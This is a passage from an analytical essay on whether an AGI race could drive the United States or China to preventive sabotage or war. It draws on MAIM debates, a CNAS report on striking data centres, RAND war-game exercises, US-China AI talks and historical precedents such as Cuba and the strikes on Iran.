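In principle, this could ease the commitment problem, because the threat of sabotage would give a rising state a reason to limit its own power for as long as the threat lasted. By the calculation above, the threat is also more believable than a threat of nuclear war, because sabotage would do less damage.

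The threat works, however, only if several things are true at once. IAPS sets out the argument as three premises, the first being that China expects almost total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence. China would also need to detect the dangerous project in time and be able to damage it seriously. The United States would then have to give up or slow down, but it might instead retaliate, or move the work somewhere safer and speed it up.

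IAPS also notes that treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification, because private companies make many of the key decisions about AI development. A warning that persuaded the White House might not persuade a company that thought it was weeks from success. IAPS expects that the government would take a more active role if China began to sabotage American projects, which would make the simplification more reasonable. Greater government involvement would also make a company's project a national one, so an attack on it would be an attack on the United States.

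Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether sabotage could stop an AI programme, and they cite an essay by the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". If there is no observable line that a project must not cross, a government might also strike too late or mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers who wrote the commentary, finds MAIM "compelling" but does not want a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, an approach he says rests on a very different view of the dangers. It aims to reduce states' vulnerability to sabotage, which MAIM relies on to restrain them.

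*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build resilience by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A state that expected to survive a rival's lead would have less reason to fight over it.

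Supporters of resilience need to address the risk that it would block limited sabotage without removing China's motive to attack. If Chinese leaders still expected lasting subordination but could not sabotage US data centres effectively, they would have to either submit or fight a much larger war. Protecting AI projects therefore does most good if the side that is behind also has a secure deterrent. Mueller's chapter in the 2025 collection, as the editors describe it, combines protection with threats of retaliation and with inducements such as transparency and shared technology. He adds that retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

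Brundage suggests baseline safety and security standards for advanced AI, enforced through inspections and graded penalties that include military action in extreme cases. He sees a critical difference between a coalition that enforces standards everyone knows in advance and a single state that attacks because no standards exist. Under such a system, a rising state would know how to avoid an attack, which it would not know under MAIM if nobody has defined what counts as a bid for dominance.

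### Does racing invite attack?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from about the same time, that a race to acquire AGI would defeat its own purpose. The main reason to race is the belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, but a rival that shares this belief has an equally good reason to stop the race by force.

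The argument can hold even if superintelligence is less powerful than the racers claim. A government that announces a national effort to achieve dominance gives its rivals evidence about both the technology and its own intentions, which raises their estimate of q in the earlier calculation. The argument is weaker if the rival does not share the racers' belief in the technology, or if it thinks its deterrent will survive. In either case, the race may waste money and compromise safety without provoking an attack.

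Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks a faster race could be safer if it is also more transparent. In her view, the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far anyone else has got and governments may misjudge each other. A quick and open race might give them the same expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. But transparency can also confirm a rival's fears. In the opening scenario, the Chinese government expects to be weaker soon because it has credible evidence of American progress.

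Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off holding back if each could trust the other to do the same. Restraint would limit the source of future power, but each side would have to be able to verify it. Brundage thinks inspectors could track the large concentrations of advanced chips that frontier systems need, though not every smaller system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection, are more pessimistic about controlling AI itself, because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore become less reliable as the stakes increased.

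## Whether leaders hold the beliefs this motive needs

Two officials could read the same intelligence about a rival's AGI project and react very differently. One who expects AGI to settle the contest between the two countries might want to stop the project by almost any means, while another who sees AGI as one of many useful technologies would probably ask for a bigger research budget.

The earlier calculation with Powell's condition gives a rough idea of how firm these beliefs must be. Even for the attack with the smallest losses for the attacker, leaders had to see at least a 33 per cent chance that their nuclear deterrent would fail. They would have to think that their rival will soon have AGI, that its lead will then grow quickly, and that the lead will eventually defeat their deterrent. If they give each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones happen, the combined chance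 is only 12.5 per cent. To reach 33 per cent, they would need to give each step about a 70 per cent chance, which takes more than a general feeling that AI matters for national power.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, examined Chinese thinking in *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published on 27 August 2026. He asks what the US and Chinese governments would do if AGI were imminent or already existed, and does not predict whether or when it will arrive.

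Stokes uses four interpretations of events in China to judge how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that its approach is probably a messy, still developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but China's AI community does not treat it as a "North Star" the way Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will.

In official statements, China's leaders clearly connect AI with power. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), another CNAS study, quotes Xi Jinping calling technology "the main arena of international competition". China's 15th Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. The armed forces want to use AI for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and Remler thinks faster military decisions could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan.

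The same plan prioritizes "AI Plus", a 2025 government initiative to spread AI through the economy and the state. A country that expects to gain mainly from using AI widely can do well with models some months behind the best. It also has less to fear from a rival's lead, because it can keep adopting and improving the technology after the rival moves ahead. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.

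Spending offers some support for this view. By Chan's figures, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But the gap could reflect limited means as much as a lack of interest, since Chan says that American chip controls and limited capital constrain Chinese developers, especially the start-ups. If Beijing emphasises practical uses because it cannot get enough chips for anything more ambitious, its stated priorities are weak evidence of what it thinks AGI would do.

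Remler's account of Chinese policy is more alarming than Chan's. He says the Communist Party treats AI as an instrument of great-power competition and seeks an advantage at every stage of the supply chain. Chinese developers train their systems on the output of better American models and obtain chips that the United States has banned. These practices show a strong wish to catch up, but they don't show that anyone in Beijing expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate the other permanently, since a government would also want better AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons.

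Rendall and colleagues think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they want the United States to avoid provoking such a race. China's position could change, because Chinese beliefs may depend partly on what Americans do. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, describes American policy since the Obama administration as a strategy for leadership in AGI. It describes the Stargate Initiative, a programme of very large data centres, as the cornerstone of an order that President Biden's administration issued in January 2025. An official in Beijing who saw American policy this way might begin to take AGI more seriously because Washington did.

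No Chinese leader is publicly known to have argued that China must act before the United States reaches AGI. This is only weak evidence that none of them believes it, because the leadership's internal discussions are secret and a government that is behind has a reason to play down the importance of the contest. The leadership's known plans suggest that it worries about American technological power, but it does not seem to expect one sudden and irreversible shift.

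### American talk of winning

Belief in such a shift is easier to find in Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Policy circles in Washington took up three ideas: that AGI would come soon, that the change would be abrupt, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. These are almost exactly the three steps in the calculation above. Combined with the rivalry with China, they led these circles to conclude that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from reaching AGI first.

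In practice, "everything" meant chip controls. Their aim was preventive, but a government needs much less confidence to adopt them than to launch an attack, because they carry much less risk. The policy is therefore evidence that some officials took the three ideas seriously, but it doesn't show how far they would go.

Others outside the government wanted the United States to move faster. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (January 2025) called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic, the American AI company, has described the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. It fears that such systems could automate repression, which until now has needed large numbers of people. Anthropic therefore fears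 what a stronger China would do, but it proposes to deal with that threat by staying ahead.

President Trump sounds much the same. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which The New York Times reported in September 2026 in an article about regulating AI. He added that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. A president who says this either expects no decline or does not want to admit one. The slogan also served domestically as an argument against rules that might slow American companies, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks AGI would do to the balance of power. His willingness to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests he is not especially afraid of a Chinese lead.

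A president confident of winning has no preventive motive. He could acquire one quickly if intelligence agencies told him that China was about to overtake the United States, or if American developers reached AGI and he wanted to keep China from following. RAND's framework treats the second case as the more likely path to preventive war. Talk of winning might then strengthen the motive, since voters and officials learn from it to think of second place as defeat.

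American proposals range from an AGI Manhattan Project to military pre-emption to ensure that nobody can build AGI, according to a 2025 article in The Dispatch. The article recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Stokes's report brought the idea of an attack to a much larger audience.

### Stokes on stopping a Chinese project

One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The published summary does not mention air strikes, nor does the description in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work that appeared a few days later.

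In the body of the report, Stokes goes further and considers what a "laggard state" might do about a rival's AGI, in passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. It could sabotage the rival's systems by sending in agents or by cyberattack, and he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, this is because states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour below the threshold of war. He points out that conventional missiles and bombs can destroy data centres, but calls this the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He writes that bombing would cross an important threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before.

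He also said at an online event on 3 September that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This account comes from *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 that relied on the South China Morning Post. The article also says that his options include a preventive strike before China has AGI. He accepts that the United States is some months ahead, but thinks that China might make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics.

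Many headlines turned these options into a demand, though Stokes recommends an exercise to find out whether and how intervention could work. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the instruction to Stokes himself. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, calls the strikes a proposal and says that critics widely regard it as reckless. The exercise Stokes recommends might well end in a decision against intervention. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied possible attacks on China's nuclear plants for more than a year and then rejected them.

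The headlines did have some basis, however, because Stokes wants the government to prepare for a decision about force, and the agencies he names would have to identify targets and think about weapons. The Kennedy administration's interest in attacking China's bomb programme began similarly, with requests for studies, but Kennedy was president and Stokes works at a think tank. His report is evidence of what some American specialists are willing to consider, but it does not show that the Trump administration has any such plan.

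His analysis also gives reasons for caution that the headlines left out. He says that reaching AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to convert the technology into wealth, military power or influence. AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and the conversion might sometimes fail. He examines five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, from faster economic growth and new weapons to a loss of control over the AI, and sets out possible limits for each. A leader who accepted all this would probably put the chance of the last of the three steps well below 70 per cent.

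Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. But he warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it. That would make a preventive attack hard to time. An attack in the first phase might destroy a project that was never going to succeed, but if a state waited for clear evidence, its rival might already have AGI and have copied it to other sites. Stokes recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which would help but probably not solve the problem.

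Other critics focused on the danger of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. Dir.bg notes that Stokes does not work through China's likely response to a bombing. This is a serious gap, because whether a preventive attack makes sense depends largely on how much the attacker expects to lose by it.

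TechRadar asks whether, if the United States may bomb Chinese data centres because it fears Chinese AGI, China may bomb American ones for the same reason. The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose if such attacks become generally accepted. Attacks on American data centres are plausible, because Iranian missiles hit Amazon's cloud data centres in 2026.

### The reaction in China

Chinese commentators reacted angrily. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, called the idea a "dangerous delusion" and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It emphasised that CNAS is close to the American government and suggested that some of Stokes's ideas might eventually become official policy. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the think tank, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. The editorial also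 described the report as a sign that efforts to contain China's technology had moved from a dispute over rules to fantasies about using force.

The editorial accuses CNAS of suggesting a "preemptive strike", although an attack on data centres to keep China from reaching AGI would be preventive. Readers in Beijing would probably be just as alarmed by either word.

The article on 华侨网 is a little more measured. It acknowledges that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but argues that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. It calls AGI a technological hypothesis not yet realized, and objects that Americans are using it as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure.

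Neither article argues that the first country to reach AGI will rule the other. Both were written in anger at American threats, and an attack on any large industrial site would probably have produced much the same response. They are public commentary, meant partly to embarrass Washington, and are little evidence of what Xi and his colleagues believe. Still, the episode gives Chinese officials another reason to expect that a stronger United States would treat China badly. Levy lists that expectation among the conditions that strengthen a preventive motive, and it could matter if those officials came to believe that AGI would bring a sudden shift in power.

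### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

Public statements cannot show how officials would behave under pressure, so RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play presidential advisers. They receive a scenario that combines an immediate crisis with a step towards much more powerful AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The participants work out what the event means for American security, debate options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.

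*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that its system has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support. The participants therefore first fear a Chinese lead, then learn that an American company may already be ahead.

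They saw that they would have to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's system was really AGI. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. This caution is sensible given the American errors about China's bomb in 1964.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a real advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

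Another disagreement was about the dangers of AI itself. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. So two advisers could agree that AGI would be enormously powerful and still give the president opposite advice.

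"Aggressive" covers a wide range of actions, and it would be wrong to count every aggressive response as a preventive use of force. Much of the discussion was about removing obstacles so that American companies could develop AI faster, through capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. The published findings include no recommendation by participants to attack China.

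The exercise makes it more plausible that beliefs about a first-mover advantage affect how much risk advisers will accept, but it cannot prove this because participants brought their own beliefs. People who are already hawkish about China may be more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend tough measures. A stronger test would give randomly assigned groups different intelligence about how long the advantage would last and compare their advice.

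Participants in a role-play also do not risk losing an election or being blamed for a nuclear war, which may make them bolder than they would be in office. The exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the scenario supplies one. Its most important limit is that the participants advise an American president. Their predictions about Chinese leaders are evidence of American expectations, not direct evidence of whether Beijing would want to fight if it learned that an American company was close to AGI.

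### Talks between Trump and Xi

Direct talks could give each government better evidence of what the other believes. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and, as Stokes notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. Before that meeting, Stokes and Remler had urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi. They thought the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new military technology.

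On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names fits the contrast between a Washington preoccupied with superintelligence and a Beijing interested in AI more generally, but it may not mean much. Washington said both sides had agreed to its term, and Beijing said it valued the American use of it.

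If an AI system did something dangerous and one government suspected the other of ordering it, an incident channel could reduce the risk of an accidental war or a mistaken pre-emptive strike, provided that both sides answer. It is not certain that they would, since Beijing refused to take the American defence secretary's call after the balloon incident in 2023.

Neither arrangement limits what the two countries can build. A preventive motive would therefore remain even if the channel were perfectly reliable, because a state that expected lasting subordination would still expect it after reassuring talks. The dialogue might eventually lead to limits that each side could verify, although Stokes expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension. His recommendations include talking to China about AGI and making sure American technology does not help China develop it.

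For now, the talks are more likely to affect beliefs than capabilities. American officials could learn whether Chinese officials take the possibility of a sudden shift in power seriously, and Chinese officials could ask what Washington would do with a lead. Both sides would have reasons not to be fully candid. The governments expect to hold their next talks by November 2026.

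## Whether an AGI crisis belongs to a different class

Talks can end a crisis only if one side can give the other what it wants. The table shows what governments wanted in past US–China cases and what ended each case, and compares these with a hypothetical crisis over an AGI lead.

| Case | Stake | Main demand | What ended it | Preventive motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | China's border, revolution in Asia | Foreign troops out of Korea | Three years of war | Yes in Beijing, among other motives |
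| China's bomb, 1960–64 | China's future power | An end to the programme | An American decision not to attack | Yes in Washington |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Taiwan's status, American credibility | No more visits, a statement against independence | Restated policy, the end of the exercises | None in Washington, at most weak in Beijing |
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Responsibility, face | Apology, investigation, punishment | Apology, explanation, payments | None found |
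| Hainan collision, 2001 | Face, the aircrew, surveillance flights | Apology (China), release (United States) | A letter and a release | None found |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Taiwan's status | That Washington correct its "mistakes" | China stopped its exercises without a concession | None found |
| Balloon, 2023 | American airspace | Admission, no repetition | The dispute faded | None found |
| AGI lead (hypothetical) | Future power | A halt to the project, or limits on it | Unknown | Yes, by assumption |

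The argument for putting the last row in a class of its own has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The motive behind a crisis determines what can settle it.
2. Words, releases and a return to the status quo could settle the crises since 1995.
3. They could not settle a crisis over an AGI lead, because the stake would be future power.
4. The peaceful outcomes since 1995 are therefore weak evidence of how an AGI crisis would end.

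### Does motive determine the outcome?

Leaders' motives limit which concessions will work. An apology won't satisfy leaders with a preventive motive, because it doesn't reduce their rival's future strength. But a crisis can also end without any concession, because such leaders sometimes decide to accept that their rival will grow stronger.

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, did this twice. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) describes his alarm at France's quick recovery from its defeat in 1871. The German general staff estimated that a French army reform would add 144,000 soldiers. The staff's chief, Helmuth von Moltke (the uncle of the Moltke who wanted war in 1912), calculated that a war in 1877 would kill 100,000 more Germans than one fought at once. When Bismarck learned that France wanted to buy 10,000 saddle horses, he banned the export of German horses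 to France, much as Washington later restricted chip exports to China.

Bismarck refused to attack France in 1875, and France kept its army reform without a war. He refused again in 1887, when his generals wanted a winter war against Russia. He believed Germany would win, but he thought victory would turn the rest of Europe against it and leave it less secure than before.

Bismarck's reasoning applies to AGI too, since a country whose project was destroyed could rebuild it and would have a new reason for hostility. A preventive motive makes a crisis harder to settle, but leaders still have to believe that an attack would leave them safer before ordering one.

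### What settled the crises since 1995

The premise about past crises fits 1999 and 2001 very well and 1995–96 fairly well. It fits 2022 less well, because Washington conceded nothing and China did not return to the earlier situation around Taiwan.

Inferring what a dispute was about from how it ended can also lead to circular reasoning. Someone who sees a dispute end with an apology may conclude that it was about an apology, and then cite the apology as proof that such disputes are easy to settle. Beijing's initial demands are better evidence, because it made them before it knew how the crisis would end. But its internal records are closed, so some doubt remains.

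The Quincy Institute's crisis manual, based largely on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, makes a similar distinction. It says that if one side were deliberately seeking a conflict, officials would need ways to end a war rather than manage a crisis. It also advises officials to divide large disputes into smaller ones, as the two governments did in 2001 when they dealt with the aircrew first and left the aircraft for later. A fear of lasting subordination is much harder to divide in this way.

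But most governments with a preventive motive are probably not that determined, so good communication and slow escalation can still help, although they do not remove the cause of the crisis.

### Trigger and stake

The event that starts a crisis may have little to do with what the two sides stand to lose. The murder of an Austrian archduke set off the crisis of 1914, but Russia's growing strength was part of what was at stake for Germany. A crisis over AGI would probably also start with something smaller than the stakes, such as a cyber intrusion, an arrest for espionage or an accident involving an AI system.

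Suppose a Chinese company's AI system breaks into an American data centre and damages it, and Beijing calls this an accident. If Washington wants an explanation, compensation and better controls, the dispute resembles the one over the Hainan collision, and a carefully worded letter might settle it. But if Washington believes the system copied a model that will let China overtake the United States within months, a letter will not restore the American lead.

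The premise that words could not settle an AGI crisis is therefore too broad if it covers every crisis involving AI. Many will be ordinary disputes about damage and blame, and the record since 1995 is a reasonable guide to those. It also suggests that settling an incident quickly is a useful precaution, because officials then have less time to connect it with their fears about the balance of power.

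But settling the incident does not remove those fears. The European powers kept the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 from becoming a general war, then went to war over the next one. A government that already wants to act may also welcome an incident as an excuse. As in past crises, each side's demands are probably the best sign of what is at stake. A demand to shut down a training run, rather than for compensation, suggests that the dispute is about the AGI lead and not just the incident.

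### Degrees of fear

Preventive fear also varies in strength. Fear of doing worse in a war over Taiwan is much milder than fear of lasting subordination, and a government can respond to the milder fear by buying weapons.

The two classes therefore overlap. A future crisis could be mainly about Taiwan's status, with AGI making both sides a little less patient. The premise that only a change in future power would settle the crisis is most convincing in the extreme case, where leaders expect never to recover.

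### Making a promise of restraint believable

Even at that end of the scale, a leading state might be able to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI let it do so easily. It calls such a threat "trampling".

They identify two difficulties. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and great power may change the existing ones. Iran's experience illustrates the problem of new leaders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) describes the 2015 nuclear deal as a brief "off-ramp" that unravelled after the United States withdrew in 2018, under a different president from the one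 who agreed to it.

Making a sacrifice to signal restraint does not solve these problems if the United States bears the loss whatever it does later. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would make the same sacrifice, because it would gain even more than a restrained government by avoiding an attack. A public promise is slightly better, because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. The damage to reputation is probably much smaller than that gain. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might no longer have any influence over Washington.

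A more promising option, in principle, is for the United States to put up collateral that it would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two places at once.

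A rival would be most reassured by AI systems that were unable to help overpower anyone, or that would refuse to. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse requests reliably. The rival would also need proof that the systems it knew about had this limit and that there were no secret systems without it. Even an AI that did only harmless-looking research might make discoveries with military uses.

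Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps for the near term. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and Congress could supervise secret weapons programmes and covert action more closely. No single step would be enough, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-derived weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were close.

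But a rival may hold back without complete reassurance. In their model, it attacks if its expected loss from being trampled is greater than its loss from war. Suppose being trampled is a loss of 1 and war is a loss of 0.5. The rival then attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 50 per cent. That chance depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it will use it to trample the rival. The last row replaces war with sabotage, which is a loss of 0.2 for the attacker, and assumes that the sabotage would work.

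| Advantage is possible | United States gets it | United States uses it to trample | Chance of being trampled | Cost of acting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 0.5 | war |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% | 0.5 | peace |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% | 0.5 | peace |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% | 0.2 | sabotage |

In the first two rows, the rival is fairly sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but a partial improvement in its view of American intentions is enough to prevent war. When the rival is less sure of that advantage, war is unattractive even if it expects the worst of Washington. Sabotage is harder to prevent. In the last row, it remains attractive unless the rival puts the chance that the United States would use its advantage below about 56 per cent.

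American promises alone would therefore not settle a crisis driven by a strong preventive motive, though promises backed by visible limits might be enough if the motive were moderate. Patell and Guest accept that a rival would be very hard to reassure if it were certain that the United States would be both dominant and hostile.

### Berlin and Cuba

The crises since 1995 are a poor guide to crises with strong preventive motives. The Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba may be better comparisons. In *Rethinking Realist Theories of Major War*, the opening chapter of a book published in 2000, Copeland traces major war to changes in relative power. He argues that states expecting a steep decline are more likely to start such a war or to take risks that could lead to one. He later applies this theory to both Berlin and Cuba.

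The Cuban missile crisis fits it well. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and expected them to be ready for use very soon. President Kennedy demanded their removal, and an apology would not have been enough. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's book when they compare the crisis with a race for superintelligence.

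Some of Kennedy's advisers did not think the balance of power was at stake. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues on the first day of the crisis that he thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. McNamara saw the missiles mainly as a domestic political problem. If he was right, the Cuban crisis had more in common with the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when the main American stake was credibility.

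Berlin is a more doubtful comparison. By 1961 East Germany was losing many of its workers through West Berlin, so its Soviet ally had reason to fear a decline. But the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Summer of '61* describes the crisis as a low-stakes dispute that escalated, since Berlin was not an existential interest for either Kennedy or Khrushchev. Moscow eventually accepted a West Berlin aligned with the United States, and Washington accepted the Berlin Wall. If fear of decline did drive the crisis, the wall remedied it by stopping the loss of workers without an attack, much as a more secure nuclear deterrent might make a rival's lead in AGI tolerable.

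Both crises ended without war, which gives some hope that nuclear powers can survive a preventive crisis. But they are only two cases, and Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. An AGI project would also be much harder to photograph than a missile site, and its owner could keep a copy after appearing to give it up.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

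Attacks on nuclear programmes are more numerous and match the motive more closely, since the attacker is usually trying to stop a rival from gaining a capability that would change their relationship. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons were attacked. The earliest was a failed British commando raid in 1942 on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most of these attacks happened during wars already under way.

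*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) analyses attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, as well as cases in which governments seriously considered attacking. States were more likely to attack a programme if they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation did not seem to deter them. In the 2010 version (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010), a history of violent conflict between the two states had a strong effect, and other researchers later obtained the same estimate from the original data and code. Their replication confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose or coded their cases.

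The United States and China have a history of violent conflict, having fought each other in Korea. Fuhrmann also notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons was on a non-democratic one. By these measures, an American attack on a Chinese AGI project looks more likely than the reverse. But the pattern may simply reflect who the attackers were, since Israel and the United States carried out several of the strikes and their main enemies were dictatorships.

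The finding about retaliation is the hardest to apply to a US–China crisis, because none of the targets in the data could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann himself thinks the risk of serious military consequences helped to deter the United States from attacking China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Governments have occasionally considered attacking the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. The one attempt he lists came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

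The same research shows how hard it is to predict an attack. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) argued that an attack on Iran was less likely than the media often implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly and Iran's programme was dispersed, possibly partly hidden and fairly easy to rebuild. Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025. By then Iran and Israel had exchanged direct strikes, so the first reason no longer applied, but there were still doubts about whether an attack would work.

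### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iranian missile bases, nuclear sites and scientists in June 2025 to stop Iran from getting closer to a bomb, according to Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025). The United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* attributes the timing partly to Iran's damaged air defences, which Iran would almost certainly have rebuilt.

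The motive for the strikes on Iran was preventive by most of the tests used for the US–China cases. The strikes targeted a source of Iran's future strength, and an Iranian promise would not have been enough to stop them. In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, Eisenstadt (2025) calls them a major gamble that upset a dangerous status quo, in which Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and trying to greatly expand its missile force.

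Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that this seemed to work at first, because the risk that Iran would build a weapon helped to limit American pressure. During 2024, as Iran's other defences weakened, its leaders came to see the programme as a vulnerability. They could easily threaten to build a bomb, but it was hard to convince anyone that they would refrain if left alone. A state on the verge of AGI would have the same difficulty reassuring its rivals, who would know that their chance to stop it was about to pass.

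The strikes of 2025 did not settle the matter, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) reports that one target was a previously unknown complex near Tehran, where scientists may have been working on the uranium core of a weapon. A ceasefire in April reduced the fighting, but American and Iranian forces were still attacking each other in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

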